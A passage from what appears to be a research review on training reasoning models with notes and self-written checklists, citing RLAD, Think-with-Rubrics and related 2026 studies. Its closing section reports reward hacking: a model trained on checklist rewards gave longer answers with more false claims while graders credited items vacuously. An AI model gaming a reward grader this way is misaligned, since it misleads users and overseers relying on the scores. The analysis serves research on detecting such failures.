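| RLAD | 38.0% → 42.5% | 23.5% → 24.8% | 87.3% → 88.4% |

Notes lowered accuracy on AMC 2023, the easiest set, for both models that hadn't trained with them. After RLAD training, notes helped on all three sets. So using notes is partly a skill a model has to learn, which may also explain why scaffolds can harm a reasoning model that hasn't trained with them.

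The model kept only part of the benefit when it worked without notes. In that setting, the RLAD version scored 0.1, 1.9 and 0.8 points higher on the three sets than the version with ordinary training. Giving it notes added another 4.4, 1.3 and 1.1 points. The notes still helped after training, especially on AIME 2025, although that set has only 30 problems.

The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 44% over ordinary training on AIME 2025, but the figures above don't support this. An increase from 37.9% to 42.5% is a relative gain of about 12%. Even with the best of four sets of notes for each problem, the score was 48.3%, a relative gain of about 27%.

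Notes from a small model can also help a much stronger one. When Qu and colleagues gave o4-mini notes from their small model, its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. This is more encouraging for a pipeline than the results from general reasoning prompts, because o4-mini was already a reasoning model. But the small model had special training, and a prompt alone may not produce notes as good.

Qu and colleagues also tried to train a single model for both jobs, but the model lost the ability to propose notes. A model with one chain of thought may have the same difficulty if its reward depends only on solving the problem. The quickest way to earn that reward may be to start solving at once.

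Hu and colleagues used a similar method to train models to write better related problems. They measured how much each problem helped a solver, then taught Qwen3-8B to prefer the most helpful ones. On three sets of maths problems, the related problems it wrote improved the solvers' performance by an average of 0.6% before training and 3.1% after, even though one of the solvers was much stronger than Qwen3-8B.

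### Training with checklists

Maths answers are right or wrong, so the reward is clear. For open questions, developers can reward an answer for meeting the items on a checklist. The model usually doesn't see the checklist, but in *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its own checklist before answering.

The experiment started from Qwen3-8B-Base and compared this method with two others: answering directly and reasoning freely first. All three versions were trained on the same instructions and reference checklists. The table gives each version's average score on three instruction-following tests. The last column gives results from EvalAgent, which measures how many expert criteria an answer meets on open-ended tasks.

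| What the model wrote before answering | Instruction following | Expert criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | – |
| Free reasoning | 54.0 | 40.0% |
| Its own checklist | 56.8 | 47.8% |
| Its own checklist, with a reward for following it | 57.9 | 50.1% |

Free reasoning was hardly better than answering directly, whereas writing a checklist added nearly 3 points. The checklist was shorter, at 231 tokens versus 401 for free reasoning in the best version. This is the most direct evidence that deciding what an answer must contain can help more than reasoning in general.

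However, the comparison used a small model trained in a mode without built-in reasoning, not one of today's reasoning models. Its free reasoning was therefore much less developed than that of a model with extensive reinforcement learning. The comparison also measures the effect of a trained habit, and prompting a model for a checklist might have less effect.

The training reward combined three parts:

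R = 0.3 · R₁ + 0.5 · R₂ + 0.2 · R₃.

R₁ measures how well the answer meets the reference checklist, and R₂ how well it meets the model's own. R₃ rewards the right format and a suitable number of items. For a correctly formatted output with *n* items,

R₃ = max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5).

The length reward, R₃, is highest at ten items and falls to zero at five or fifteen. Without it, the model could write a few easy items and satisfy them all. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the average checklist on EvalAgent shrank from 8.3 items to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. Removing it had little effect on tests with explicit instructions, because the request already named most of what the answer needed.

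Training improved both the list and its use. The original model's checklists covered 31.5% of the expert criteria on EvalAgent, and training with all three rewards raised this to 43.6%. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a version that had only learned the format met about 60% of its own checklist, while the fully trained model met about 78%. The trained model still often left criteria off its list and failed to meet items on it, so even a model with this training could benefit from a check of its list and its answer.

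The source of the checklist matters too. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists based on sample answers with checklists a model wrote from the instruction alone. Training on the answer-based checklists gave results 2% to 3% better on two tests and equal on a third. This agrees with the finding in *Rubricon* that criticising a written answer improved a checklist more than merging several drafts.

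A model can learn from criteria it writes for its own reasoning. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), accuracy on two sets of maths problems rose steadily during training when the only reward came from such criteria. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the criteria must have contained useful information.

### When training rewards coverage

A model that learns to satisfy a checklist may give answers that are more complete but worse overall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using another model to decide which checklist items each answer met. They then compared its answers with those it gave before training.

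In the medical run with an accurate grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions. When the same judges rated the answers without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
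| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained answers became longer and contained more false claims, and the checklists may have contributed by focusing on what to include. Items that asked for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Facts that an answer should mention are easier to list than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the weighting and the answers as a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted checklists.

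The model in this study wasn't a reasoning model, but the incentive to mention more risks could affect one too. In the fridge example, if a checklist gave credit for every risk mentioned, an answer with ten warnings would score higher than one that explains the resting time clearly. A better checklist would also penalise false claims and warnings that don't apply.

Inaccurate graders are another problem. In medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of a weaker grader's newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. The weaker grader often gave credit when an answer met only one part of an item, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. A more accurate grader made the same kinds of mistake, but far less often.

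*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, "vacuous credit", in which a grader credits an item even though the answer lacks the required information. It found that graders could still give credit after the researchers removed that information from the answer.

A tester can use the same idea on a pipeline's final check. After the checker confirms that an answer tells the user to stand the fridge upright, the tester deletes that instruction from the answer and asks again. If the checker still replies "yes", it can't be trusted to catch the omission.
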